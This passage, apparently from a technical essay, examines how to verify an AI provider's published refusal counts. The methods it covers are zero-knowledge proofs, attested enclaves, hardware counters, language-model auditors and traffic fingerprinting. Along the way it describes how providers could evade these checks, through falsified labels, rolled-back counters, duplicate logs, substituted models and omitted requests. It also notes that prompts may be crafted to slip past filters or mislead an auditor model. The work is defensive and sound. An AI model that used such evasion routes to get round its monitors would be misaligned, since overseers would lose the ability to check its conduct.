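3. Wherever the public bit is 1, everyone flips the provider's secret bit by replacing its commitment C with g/C. This turns a hidden 0 into a hidden 1, and a hidden 1 into a hidden 0.
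4. Everyone multiplies the 400 resulting commitments by the day's commitments. The provider opens only this product and subtracts 200.

The product contains the refusal count plus the number of coins that came up 1, which averages 200. The provider subtracts this average before publishing, so if the product opens as 11,707, the provider publishes 11,507. In this example the noise is +7 and the true count is 11,500, but only the provider knows that.

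The provider commits to its bits before it sees the public ones, so it can't choose the noise, and it keeps its bits hidden so that the verifier can't calculate the noise. But the verifier can't tell whether the provider chose its bits at random. If they were all 0, anyone could work out the noise from the public bits and recover the exact count. The proof therefore protects the accuracy of the count, but users still have to trust the provider with their privacy.

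This simple method needs more noise than the geometric distribution. With 400 coins, the count is usually within 20 of the truth, compared with 6 for the geometric distribution. Very lopsided coin tosses can reveal more than the ε = 0.5 guarantee allows, but their probability is less than one in a million. The extra commitments and proofs take up about 64 KB for each published count.

The provider could still wait for the public bits, calculate the noise and refuse to open the product if it disliked the result. Verifiers should treat a missing count as a failed check, whatever reason the provider gives.

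## Proving that the filter gave the recorded decision

A hidden sum proves that the labels in a log add up to the published count, but the provider could have written any labels it liked. The provider could also prove in zero knowledge that each label matches its filter's decision, so nobody would have to read the prompts to check. But this would take a lot of computation, because the proof has to cover a complete run of the filter for every request.

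### The full statement

Suppose one filter makes all the decisions. It is a function F that takes the filter's *weights* W (the numbers it learned in training) and a prompt p, and returns 1 to refuse the prompt or 0 to let it through. W also includes the score above which the filter refuses, so that the provider can't quietly move it. The inputs for a day with N requests are:

- Public: the root of the day's log, the number of requests N, a commitment K to the filter, and the refusal count R
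- Secret: the prompts p₁ to p_N, all the nonces, and the weights W

The provider claims that these satisfy four conditions:

1. K is a commitment to W.
2. For every i from 1 to N, record i under the root contains commitments to the prompt pᵢ and a label bᵢ.
3. For every i, bᵢ = F(W, pᵢ).
4. b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N = R.

Without condition 1, the provider could make up a new filter for each record to get the label it wanted. Without condition 2, it could run the real filter on prompts that aren't in the log. If the provider updates the filter during the day, each record also has to name the version in use at the time. Otherwise the provider could pick an old version that gives the label it wants.

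*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives a simpler example of such a statement. A citizen proves that their income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without revealing the income. In practice, the income would have to come from a record the citizen can't change, such as a tax return. Otherwise, they could prove the claim with any low number. Condition 2 prevents the same problem with prompts.

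Most research on proofs for machine learning deals with an easier case. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who sends an input, receives a result, and wants proof that the promised model produced it. Only the weights are secret in that case. The verifier of a refusal count isn't the user, so the prompts and individual results must also stay secret.

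*Confidential Guardian* (2025) comes closer. It deals with providers that artificially lower a model's confidence as an excuse for declining to serve certain people. The provider commits to its model and a reference dataset, proves the model's prediction for every item, and then proves a statistic about all the predictions. A refusal count has the same structure, but with live traffic in place of the reference dataset.

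A real system rarely has just one filter. Of the 11,500 refusals in the earlier example, one filter blocked 3,000 prompts before they reached the model, another withheld 2,500 outputs, and the model itself declined 6,000 prompts. For the output filter, the secret inputs would have to include the outputs. For the model's own refusals, F would be the entire language model, plus a rule for recognising a refusal in its text. The provider might therefore publish a proven count of 5,500 for the two filters and a separate, unproven count of 6,000 for the model.

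### Where the cost comes from

Condition 4 takes little computation, since a provider using the bit proofs described earlier can process a million labels in a few minutes. Condition 3 takes much more because the prover has to account for every step of the filter's arithmetic.

A toy example is a filter that counts the clothing words and the people named in a prompt. It multiplies these counts by the secret weights 3 and 4, adds the results, subtracts 5, and replaces a negative total with 0. It refuses the prompt if the total is above 4. A prompt with two clothing words and one named person gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 − 5 = 5, so the filter refuses it.

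The provider commits to all these numbers and proves that each multiplication and addition is correct. Proof systems handle these operations well, but replacing negative numbers with 0 is a different kind of operation, so the provider proves that the hidden pair (5, 5) appears in a public table of valid pairs, such as (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (5, 5). It uses another table for the final comparison with 4. The verifier learns which operations took place but none of the secret numbers.

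A filter with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it reads, so it needs about 140 billion to produce a one-bit label for a 20-word prompt.

### A credit model as a test case

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* describes ZKMLOps, a framework that turns such proofs into a routine audit procedure. In its worked example, a financial institution has to convince an auditor that its credit-risk scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model. The audit has four steps:

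1. *Setup*: the institution translates the model into additions, multiplications and lookup tables, and publishes a hash of the result.
2. *Key exchange*: it gives the auditor the key for checking proofs.
3. *Proof*: it runs the model on an input from an approved dataset and produces the proof.
4. *Verification*: the auditor checks the proof against the model's hash and the Merkle root of the approved dataset.

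A central program runs the steps in order and stores the files, so a company can switch to another proof system without rebuilding everything else. In tests, this coordination added about half a second to each audit, whatever the size of the model.

The model's hash corresponds to K in the refusal statement, and the dataset's root corresponds to the root of the log. But a regulator has approved the dataset, whereas the provider writes its own log.

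The test model for the credit example has 7,800 weights and takes 24 numbers about an applicant. On an Apple M4 Pro computer, a proof took 0.74 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check, and was 20.8 KB. The model alone runs in 6.7 microseconds, so proving the run took about 110,000 times as long. A million such proofs would take one computer 8.6 days, so nine computers could keep up with the example provider. However, a model this small couldn't judge free text.

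The paper also tested five versions of the image classifier MobileNet-v2, with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights. Each took about 7.8 seconds to prove because the software padded them all to the same size, even though the largest does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. The timings also come from single runs, so they are a poor guide to proving times for bigger models. *Bionetta* (2025) reports 24.5 seconds for the same type of network with its own proof system.

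The ZKMLOps paper recommends full proofs for audits on demand, where an auditor questions a single decision and may need to check the evidence again months later. For a continuous stream of requests, it recommends proving only a sample or using protected hardware. Proving one request in 1,000 divides the average proving computation per request by about 1,000, but gives only statistical evidence about the others.

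### What it costs to prove a text filter

Filters that read text need much larger networks. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) gives figures for nanoGPT, a tiny language model that researchers use to compare proof systems, and *ZKTorch* (2025) gives figures for GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports how long the existing system zkLLM takes for Llama-2-7B. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proves runs of Qwen3-0.6B but checks only random parts of each run.

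| Network | Weights | Hardware | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model (ZKMLOps) | 7,800 | Apple M4 Pro | 0.74 s | 20.8 KB | 0.15 s |
| nanoGPT | 0.25 million | MacBook Pro M3 | 14 s | – | 0.52 s |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | CPU server | 599 s | – | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B (partial check) | 0.6 billion | RTX 6000D GPU | 450 s | 8.4 MB | 0.01 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | GPU | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |

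Proving Llama-2-7B's output takes less time than proving GPT-2's, although Llama-2-7B is 60 times larger, because zkLLM runs on graphics chips (GPUs) and was built specifically for language models. Progress has also been fast. An older system needed 3,601 seconds for GPT-2 on the same machine.

The Llama-2-7B figure is the most relevant because Meta built its first Llama Guard filter on that model. At 388.3 seconds each, proofs for the example day's 1,000,000 requests would take one prover 12.3 years, so the provider would need about 4,500 provers to keep up. The proofs would take up 183 GB, and a verifier would need 27 days to check them one at a time.

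*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately, so 14 machines can work on a 12-layer model at once. This shortens the wait for a single proof but doesn't reduce the total computation.

The proving overhead may fall much further. Song cites a system called FlashProve, whose proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time eight H100 chips take to read the prompt. This is a fair comparison because a filter does little more than read the prompt. The ratio is far below the credit model's factor of 110,000.

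### Proving only a sample

Proving the filter's decision for a sample of records is already practical. The provider proves the sum for all the records, waits for the public random draw described earlier, and then proves the decision only for the records that the draw selects. For 300 refusals, this would take one prover about 32 hours, and the verifier could check the proofs in 12 minutes.

If all 300 proofs are valid, the verifier gets the same statistical guarantee as if a person had inspected 300 records and found no errors, but nobody has to read the prompts. Proofs also catch cases where the provider answered a request but recorded an invented refusal, which an inspector would miss. The provider can't produce a valid proof for such a record because the filter let the prompt through.

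Proofs could help most with sampling answers, because so many answers are private and harmless. Suppose the provider has recorded 1,500 refusals as answers to avoid accusations of censorship. The verifier needs proofs for about 2,000 random answers to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of these refusals. One prover could produce them in nine days, or nine provers in one day, and nobody would have to read the 2,000 conversations.

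### Why an honest provider may fail the check

These proofs require exact arithmetic, but AI systems usually use approximate arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A filter that refuses at 1.01 would let the prompt through with the first order and refuse it with the second.

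GPUs split long sums among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time, for example when they handle a different number of users' requests together. This can change the result slightly. In a chatbot, such a small difference can change one word, and then all the text after it. A filter makes only one decision, so its label changes only if the score is very close to the limit.

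Existing proof systems usually avoid the problem by proving the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. As Song points out, this isn't the version that served the user, so an honest provider may be unable to prove a result it produced. A missing proof also reveals something about the secret data. With a refusal filter, it would suggest that the prompt scored close to the limit, which would help someone trying to get past the filter.

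The provider could run the whole-number version for real requests too, so that the proof matches exactly. This is inefficient on modern GPUs, but a filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so the extra computation might be acceptable. Alternatively, the verifier could accept either label for scores within a narrow band around the limit. The provider would then have to prove how many scores fell within the band. If 100 did, the refusal count could be wrong by up to 100.

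### Committing to every response and auditing a few

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, deal with both the cost and the rounding problem. They want to catch AI companies that save money by secretly replacing the advertised model with a smaller one, running it at lower precision, or charging for more text than it generated. The audit works like this:

1. The company publishes a hash of a full-precision version of its model.
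2. For every response, it records the scores that led the model to each word, and sends the user a commitment to them.
3. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and sends a request. As soon as the response arrives, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
4. The company reruns the request on the full-precision model, makes it choose the same words, and proves how far its scores are from the recorded ones.

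Making both runs choose the same words prevents a small rounding difference from producing a completely different text. The auditor then checks how often the two runs' probabilities are far apart. If the served model gives two words probabilities of 68 and 32 per cent, and the full-precision model gives them 70 and 30, the distance is 0.02. With an honestly served 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017 per cent of the words. Lower precision raised this to 1.7 per cent, and substituting an 8-billion-weight model raised it to 11.

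A single audit detected a substituted model 42 to 99 per cent of the time, but detected lower precision only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of the time. Running many audits makes up for the low rate. If a company cheats on a tenth of its requests and each audit of a cheated response has a 1 per cent chance of detecting it, 3,000 audits have a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one cheated response. Guo and colleagues chose the limits so that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest responses would fail. They had to estimate this failure rate statistically because they tested only a few thousand responses and none of the honest ones failed.

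Recording and committing to the scores slowed the system by 1 per cent or less, but the audits took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary run. The prototype ran the audits in a protected area of an Intel processor instead of using zero-knowledge proofs, so the auditor has to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge version would probably need far more computation.

### Why the commitment has to come first

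The company needs to commit to its evidence before an auditor asks for it. Otherwise, it can serve everyone else with the cheap model and run the advertised one just for the auditor. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, simulated this attack on a scheme without prior commitments, which failed to detect any of the substitute models tested. When the provider had to commit to a summary of the model's internal activity beforehand, Liu detected every substitute tested. The commitments added at most 2.1 per cent to the running time when the model handled 32 requests together.

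Other designs commit to more of the model's internal values and open a few of them on request. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this adds 0.97 per cent to the time needed to run LLaMA2. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole run.

These designs are less suitable for a secret filter. Baser and colleagues assume that the model is public, and every proof in the other protocol reveals some of the filter's weights and internal values. Repeated checks could gradually expose the filter, and the internal values can reveal information about the prompt.

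### Adapting the audits to refusals

None of these systems was tested on refusal counts, so what follows is an inference from their designs. A provider could store a commitment to the filter's score in each record, publish the root, and later prove that the scores in a random sample are close to those the committed filter would give. The extra work for ordinary requests should be small.

The economic assumption doesn't apply to refusal counts, though. Guo and colleagues consider only companies that cheat to save or make money, and exclude attacks that increase the cost of computation. Liu relies partly on a similar argument, that a provider running the advertised model to produce a convincing commitment saves almost nothing by also running a substitute. But a provider that falsifies refusals isn't trying to save computing time. It can run the right filter on every request, commit to the right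 score, and then write the wrong label.

The label therefore needs an exact check. Song's default settings accept a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong. They catch a provider that runs a different model, because almost every step will differ, but they can miss a reversed filter decision, which requires changing only the final comparison. The provider should prove this comparison exactly for every record in the sample, with rounding allowed only in the score calculation.

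False labels may also be much rarer than the cheating that Guo and colleagues look for. They assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests, whereas 1,500 false labels affect only 0.15 per cent of the million requests in the example day. If checking a falsely labelled request reliably exposes the false label, the verifier needs 2,000 proofs from the whole log to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If each such check has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing the label, the verifier needs 200,000.

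The sample should also come from the whole log, not just from the auditor's own requests. To test a filter properly with their own requests, auditors would have to send forbidden prompts from accounts that look like those of real abusers, and a provider might learn to recognise those accounts. Sampling real users' records avoids this problem, but the proofs must then be zero-knowledge because the auditor has no right to see those users' prompts.

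### A bad filter can produce a valid proof

The filter might work badly even if all 1,000,000 records have valid proofs. A filter that refuses every prompt containing the letter z satisfies all four conditions, and so does one that allows every request for sexualised images.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer can prove a language model's score on a public evaluation text while keeping the weights secret. A filter's developer could similarly prove that the filter blocks 95 per cent of a published set of harmful prompts. As with Sabey's published tests, though, the developer could train the filter on those prompts.

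Proving that the filter was right about real, secret prompts is harder because somebody has to judge whether they were harmful. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* examines claims that depend on an outside judgment, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. It shows that no method can prove all such claims in zero knowledge, even if the verifier has plenty of time. Intuitively, the verifier would need to ask the outside judge about the secret data, and the question would reveal it.

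The paper also shows how to get round this by having the judge sign each answer. For a refusal log, a trusted inspector could read 300 sampled prompts and sign a judgment of each. The provider could then prove to the public that its filter agreed with the inspector on, say, 280 of them, without revealing any prompts or individual judgments. One person or organisation still has to read the prompts, and everyone else has to trust that inspector's judgment.

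### False records with valid proofs

The proof also covers only the requests in the log, so omission and padding remain possible. The provider could also replace a prompt. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and gets an answer, but the provider records a request for bomb-making instructions instead. The filter returns "refuse" on the recorded prompt, so the label is correct and the proof is valid. The user could expose the replacement if they keep a signed receipt containing a commitment to the real prompt and check it against the log.

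Even if the prompt and the label are both genuine, the provider might not have followed the filter's decision. Its software could run the filter, record "refused" and send the answer anyway. The ZKMLOps paper describes a similar problem, the *deployment integrity gap*, in which a company proves things about the approved model while its live service runs another one. It suggests using protected hardware that certifies which software is running, or a chain of hashes that links every input and output the service handles to the approved model. The hash chain would still depend on the provider to record what it really sent.

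## Protected hardware that vouches for the filter and the log

A proof that the filter would refuse a prompt doesn't stop the provider's software from answering it anyway. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence about the software that handled the request. Some processors can supply this evidence by running a program in an *enclave*, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor then signs an *attestation*, a statement of which program is running there. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft already offers AI models in enclaves and that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar services.

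### How a chip identifies a program

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the usual procedure. Suppose a public program f takes a prompt x and a secret input s, such as the provider's own model, and produces a reply r:

1. When the enclave loads f, the hardware hashes the program. The result is the *measurement* m, and changing a single line of code changes it.
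2. The program runs and hashes the prompt and the reply together, which gives d = H(x ‖ r).
3. The hardware signs m and d with a protected key. A certificate from the chip maker or cloud company shows that the key is genuine.
4. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates d from the prompt and the reply, and compares m with a measurement they have calculated from the published source code.

Neither hash includes the secret input s, so the provider doesn't have to reveal it. But the prompt is hashed, so a refusal log should use a commitment with a nonce instead of the plain hash.

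Step 4 works only if the verifier can turn the source code into exactly the file that the enclave loaded, which ordinary compilers don't guarantee. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for which Google has made this possible. Google also lists the approved programs in a public log, which users' devices check before they upload anything, so it can't quietly give some users a different program.

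An attestation also needs a date, because a provider could otherwise reuse an old one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes a timestamp from a trusted authority among its checks. It also has the verifier check the hash of each application against the original file, in case someone gave the enclave a different file.

### A signed report with each answer

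Jin and colleagues worry that the developer of an AI agent, a chatbot that can also use tools such as web search, might advertise a safety filter and never run it. In their design, a public program called a *wrapper* contains a known open-source filter and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The developer then loads the agent as the secret input, so the agent's instructions stay private.

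The tests used an enclave on Amazon's cloud and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. The two filters were Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out factual claims and checks them against web searches.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
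| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The paper gives an average increase of 34 per cent, but the mean of these four is 30 per cent. Producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. For a reply with one Llama Guard check, the total delay is about one second.

The enclave needed a larger machine because all its software has to stay in memory. That machine costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, which is 18.5 times as much but only $4.61 a day.

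Jin and colleagues also tested the check by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times, and it detected every change. These tests showed whether the software works as designed, but did not include attempts to break the hardware.

### What the signed report leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety, because the filter can be wrong. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. A developer can also study the public filter to look for wordings that get past it. A financial news agent, for instance, could have a valid attestation and still give misleading advice.

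The wrapper might also have a security hole. The measurement doesn't cover the secret agent, so an agent that could run commands inside the enclave might switch the filter off. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not executable code. They also want verifiers to insist on filters that other researchers have tested, since most users can't judge a filter from its code.

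In the prototype, Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 both ran on outside companies' servers. The enclave could show which service it had contacted, but not which model that service ran. For a refusal count, a provider would need to run the filter inside the enclave, probably on a graphics chip with similar protection, such as the Nvidia H100 that Shiina and colleagues used.

In the prototype's chat version, the attestation covered only the reply. That would be a serious flaw in a refusal log, because a signed "I can't help with that" could be paired with any prompt.

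### Adding a daily counter

The wrapper attests single answers and doesn't count anything. It could be extended to sign a daily refusal count, although nobody in the work described here has tested this:

1. Users encrypt their requests so that only the enclave can read them.
2. The wrapper runs the filter and adds 1 to its total of answers, refusals or errors.
3. It enters a record in the log, with the outcome and a commitment to the prompt.
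4. It sends the answer only if the filter allowed it.
5. At midnight, it produces a report with the date, the three totals, the log's root and a hash of the filter, and the hardware signs it.

For the example day, the report would show 988,000 answers, 11,500 refusals and 500 errors. The verifier could check it in milliseconds without seeing any records. The filter could stay secret as long as the wrapper accepted only its weights and ran them with public code. That code would define what counts as a refusal, so a provider that changed the definition would change the measurement.

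The provider still controls the power supply and can restart the enclave from old data. Suppose it saves a copy of the wrapper's data at noon, when the count is 5,750, and restarts the enclave from that copy at six in the evening, when the count is 8,625. The count returns to 5,750, omitting the 2,875 refusals since noon, while the program and its measurement stay the same.

A *monotonic counter*, a hardware counter that can only go up, prevents this. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes the standard method. Each time the enclave saves its data, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, the wrapper rejects the noon copy because its stored value is lower than the counter's. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that the counter must resist tampering and keep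 its value when the power fails.

If the wrapper saved its data only once an hour, a well-timed crash could still erase about 480 refusals. The wrapper should therefore log each outcome before it releases the answer. Shiina and colleagues used this rule in a system that shows users what an AI agent has disclosed about them. No user data can leave the agent's enclave until a second enclave, which keeps the log, has confirmed the entry. On a benchmark where agents make frequent calls to outside services, this added 0.44 per cent to the running time. Waiting for a log entry before every answer may therefore add little delay.

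The same paper explains that a provider could equivocate despite the enclaves by running two copies of the logging program, sending some records to each, and showing the verifier only one copy. Both copies would pass attestation because a measurement identifies the program, not the copy. In the paper's system, each log creates its own key when it starts, and the agent's enclave reports which log it uses. Users check this before they send any data, and later check that the records they receive carry the same log's signature.

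| What the provider does | Effect of an attested counter |
|---|---|
| Mislabels a request | Prevented, because the wrapper records the outcome and acts on it |
| Rewrites records or restores an old count | Detected, if the hardware counter works |
| Shows verifiers different logs | Detected, if they all know the right log's key |
| Omits a request | Prevented only for requests that enter the enclave |
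| Adds invented requests | Not prevented, because the filter really does refuse them |

### Speed and trust compared with zero-knowledge proofs

The Llama Guard check took about half a second, while a zero-knowledge proof for a model of similar size takes over six minutes. The comparison is rough because the enclave didn't run Llama Guard, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also describes enclaves as an efficient way to run generative models and cryptographic methods as computationally demanding. Rounding also causes less trouble with enclaves, because the attestation covers the result the program produced and nobody has to reproduce it in exact arithmetic.

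In return, the verifier has to trust more people. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions and correct proof software. An attestation also relies on the company that controls the signing key, which was Amazon in the tests by Jin and colleagues. If Amazon used the same enclaves to prove its own refusal count, it would be vouching for itself. Cheu and colleagues say their system depends on the chip maker and the service provider being independent and not colluding.

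Published attacks on protected hardware have undermined attestation, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that attestation is "not proof of absolute security". A provider that obtained a signing key could sign any count. It would make sense to combine a daily attested count with zero-knowledge proofs for a few hundred randomly chosen records. A provider that forged a count would then also have to pass the checks on those records.

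### A language model as the inspector

Neither method shows whether the refusals were justified. Checking that requires reading the prompts, and *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses a language model in an enclave to do this. The model, called the *auditor*, can search and read the owner's private files. The verifier sends it questions and gets back one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks any other output.

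The owner hashes every file before the audit starts, so it can't change them in response to the questions. The owner also limits the number of questions. Each answer reveals at most 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to copy a 256-bit secret key.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The verifier, also a language model, broke five broad questions into shorter ones. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. The auditor found that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly in two, and not at all in one. Rowstron read the unexpected verdicts and thought they seemed correct. When the verifier received the wrong paper, all 21 answers were correctly "no".

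The auditor was less reliable on matters of judgement, such as whether the code looked complete or was good enough for everyday use. These answers shouldn't depend on which paper the verifier has, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed when it had the wrong paper. Rowstron puts the figure at under 20 per cent, which is right only if the total includes the questions about the paper itself.

As another check, Rowstron gave the code to Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, which disputed 11 of the 105 answers or the reasons for them, all on the questions of judgement. In one case, the auditor had called the code complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty. The two systems aren't fully independent, because both used Google's Gemini models and Gemini CLI had access to the auditor's verdicts.

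The experiment doesn't show that the privacy protection works in practice. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so the experiment only simulated the enclave. The auditor also sent what it read to Google's servers, because smaller models that fit inside an enclave performed worse. A provider that did this with refused prompts would give another company access to them.

### Judging refusals inside the enclave

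In a refusal audit, the model could read the 300 refusals chosen by the public random draw and judge whether each request was harmful. Giving a separate four-way answer for each record could reveal up to 600 bits. Fixing the question in advance and releasing only the number of harmful requests would be safer. That number has 301 possible values, so it can reveal only slightly more than 8 bits.

The model's mistakes would distort the result. On the example day, about 91 of the 300 sampled refusals are for harmless requests. A model that misjudged 10 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest would label about 103 requests harmless, raising the estimated share of needless refusals from 30 to 34 per cent. A human inspector could read some of the same records to measure the error rate and correct the estimate.

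A model would save far more reading with answered requests, where harmful ones are rare. Estimating their number to within 20 per cent would otherwise mean reading about 47,000 conversations. Suppose the model flags 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The inspector would then read about 555 conversations, 86 of them harmful. About ten harmful conversations would be missed among the roughly 46,000 that nobody read.

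Refused prompts are a particularly difficult test because many of the people who wrote them were trying to fool an AI model. A prompt that tricked the filter might also trick the auditor. Rowstron admits that the owner of the data could plant misleading instructions in it, and relies on the signed record of the audit to deter this. That record wouldn't deter users, who sign nothing and don't know an audit will take place.

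Google runs a similar system on real data. Users' devices encrypt records of how they use AI tools, a language model in an enclave labels each record, and the system releases only totals with added noise. Cheu and colleagues designed it to protect privacy, not to prove that the totals are right. The devices check rules that specify how the records are added up and how much noise is added, but not what instructions the model gets. A provider could therefore change what the model labels as harmful without breaking those rules. A refusal audit would have to fix the model and its instructions too.

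### Requests that never reach the enclave

An enclave can count only the requests that the provider sends to it. To find the rest, a verifier needs a record of the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such a record exists. The paper describes a system for catching intruders who smuggle out a model by hiding pieces of it in ordinary answers. The system reruns a random sample of logged requests and looks for answers that the model wouldn't have given.

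The method depends on a secure log of everything that passes between the model's servers and the gateway to the outside world. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could avoid detection by sending answers that the log never records, or by logging a different text from the one sent. They suggest signing the entries with a key that exists only on the logging device. Other systems would keep copies of the entries' hashes and regularly check that the entries were still in the log.

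In that case, the company has every reason to install an honest device because it is the victim, but with refusal counts it is the suspect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for parties that don't trust each other, such as countries that have signed a treaty on AI. It sits at the boundary of the data centre, hashes everything that goes in or out, and sends the verifier only the hashes. Optical splitters copy the light signals in the cables, so each side can check the other's equipment without interfering with it.

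Storing the traffic itself would be much harder than storing hashes of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a device recording everything on a fast connection inside a data centre could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. With hashes, the provider keeps the data and produces it on request, so it has to store users' conversations for as long as the verifier might ask for them.

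For a refusal count, the verifier would choose hashes from the traffic instead of records from the provider's log. For each hash, the provider would have to produce the matching request in a secure facility, without the verifier seeing the text, and point to its entry in the log. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching misreporting that affects 0.1 per cent of records, which would be 1,000 missing requests on the example day. The checks wouldn't expose padding, because an employee's script can send prompts from outside the building, just as ordinary users do.

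Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, but a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing equipment that does similar work at full speed, and expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

The device also has to be the only connection in or out of the building, so somebody would have to guard against hidden ones. Even then, a provider could serve the same model from an undeclared data centre or rented machines, and those requests would never pass through the device or enter the enclave. As with missing receipts, users who had obtained forbidden material would have no reason to report a missing attestation. If xAI had sent only Grok's requests from X through monitored machines, its signed count could have been correct for X but left out every request made through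 Grok's app or website.
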